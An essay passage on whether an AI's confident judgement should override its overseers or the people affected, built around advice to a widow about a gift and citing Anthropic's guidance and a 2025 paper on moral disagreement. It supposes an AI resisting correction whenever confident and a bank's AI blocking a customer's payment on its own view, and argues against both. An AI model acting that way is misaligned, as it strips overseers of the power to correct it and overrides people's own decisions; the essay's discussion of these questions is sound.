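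An evaluator could use such checks on parts of the advice to the widow. If the AI claims that she can afford to give away £5,000, the evaluator can compare randomly chosen lines of its budget with bank statements. But the claim that a gift is the best choice fails the first condition if reasonable people hold different standards, and it fails the second regardless, because no question about the son's pride or his mother's fears has a known chance of exposing a mistake in how the AI weighed them. Even ten excellent answers to ten probing questions would not count as evidence under this method.

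### When a confident model disagrees with its overseers

An AI might be right about something its developers can't yet see, and might in some sense know that it is right. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. It says it is creating entities whose abilities may come to exceed those of humans, and it expects parts of its current thinking to look mistaken later, perhaps deeply. It wants Claude to understand situations well enough to work out any rule the company might have given it, and to find the best action where such rules fail.

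Yet in the same document, the company asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". For now, the company gives this priority over Claude acting on its broader ethical views, because training is still imperfect and a model could have harmful values or false beliefs without anyone, including the model itself, noticing. If a model resisted correction whenever it was confident, people could correct it only when it already had doubts.

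Claude can disagree with its overseers, object and decline some instructions, but it shouldn't actively prevent the appropriate people from stopping it. An overseer can therefore doubt her own judgement and still keep the power to intervene. She might think the AI is probably right about the gift and let it advise the widow, but not let it transfer the money.

The drawback of such a policy is that overseers will sometimes stop a model that was right, and this drawback grows as the model's judgement improves. But overseers can't measure that improvement by the model's confidence, just as KataGo's opponents couldn't have learned from its 99 per cent that its ring of stones was safe. They need outside evidence before they relax the policy. Until they have it, stopping a good action is often easier to put right than failing to stop a disastrous one, though this argument is weaker where delay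 would be disastrous. The document also describes what Anthropic intends, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

### Reasons that the people affected can accept

An AI's judgement might be excellent without entitling anyone to impose it on people. The widow can ignore advice she dislikes, but she couldn't ignore the decision if her bank used an AI to decide whether elderly customers may make large gifts and it blocked her payment. Even if the AI was right that she would regret the gift, she could object that the bank had applied a view about security and generosity that she reasonably rejects, and had given her no reason she could accept.

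In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting the public's opinions, training on raters' preferences, and training on written principles, as in constitutional AI. According to a summary by MINT, their research group, they argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods provides sufficient grounds for believing the AI's controversial judgements or the political legitimacy to act on them.

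The two failures call for different remedies. Better evidence that the AI judges well would help with the first, but it wouldn't by itself give the bank authority over the widow. A neighbour who is always right about money has no authority to freeze her account either.

One objection is that people constantly live under decisions whose reasoning they can't follow. Few defendants understand the law of evidence, yet most accept that a court may apply it to them. They are largely accepting the procedure, in which a public body makes the rules, the judge has to give reasons that a lawyer can examine, and the defendant can appeal. A similar procedure might make an AI's controversial judgements acceptable to people who don't understand them. But a developer's private tests are not such a procedure, however well the AI scores, because the developer chose the raters and set the standard.

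The demand for acceptable reasons protects only people whose objections are reasonable. If everyone had to agree, a son who was emptying his mother's account could veto any rule that stopped him. Someone therefore has to decide which objections are reasonable. If the AI or its developers decide, the widow may fairly ask why she should accept that judgement too.
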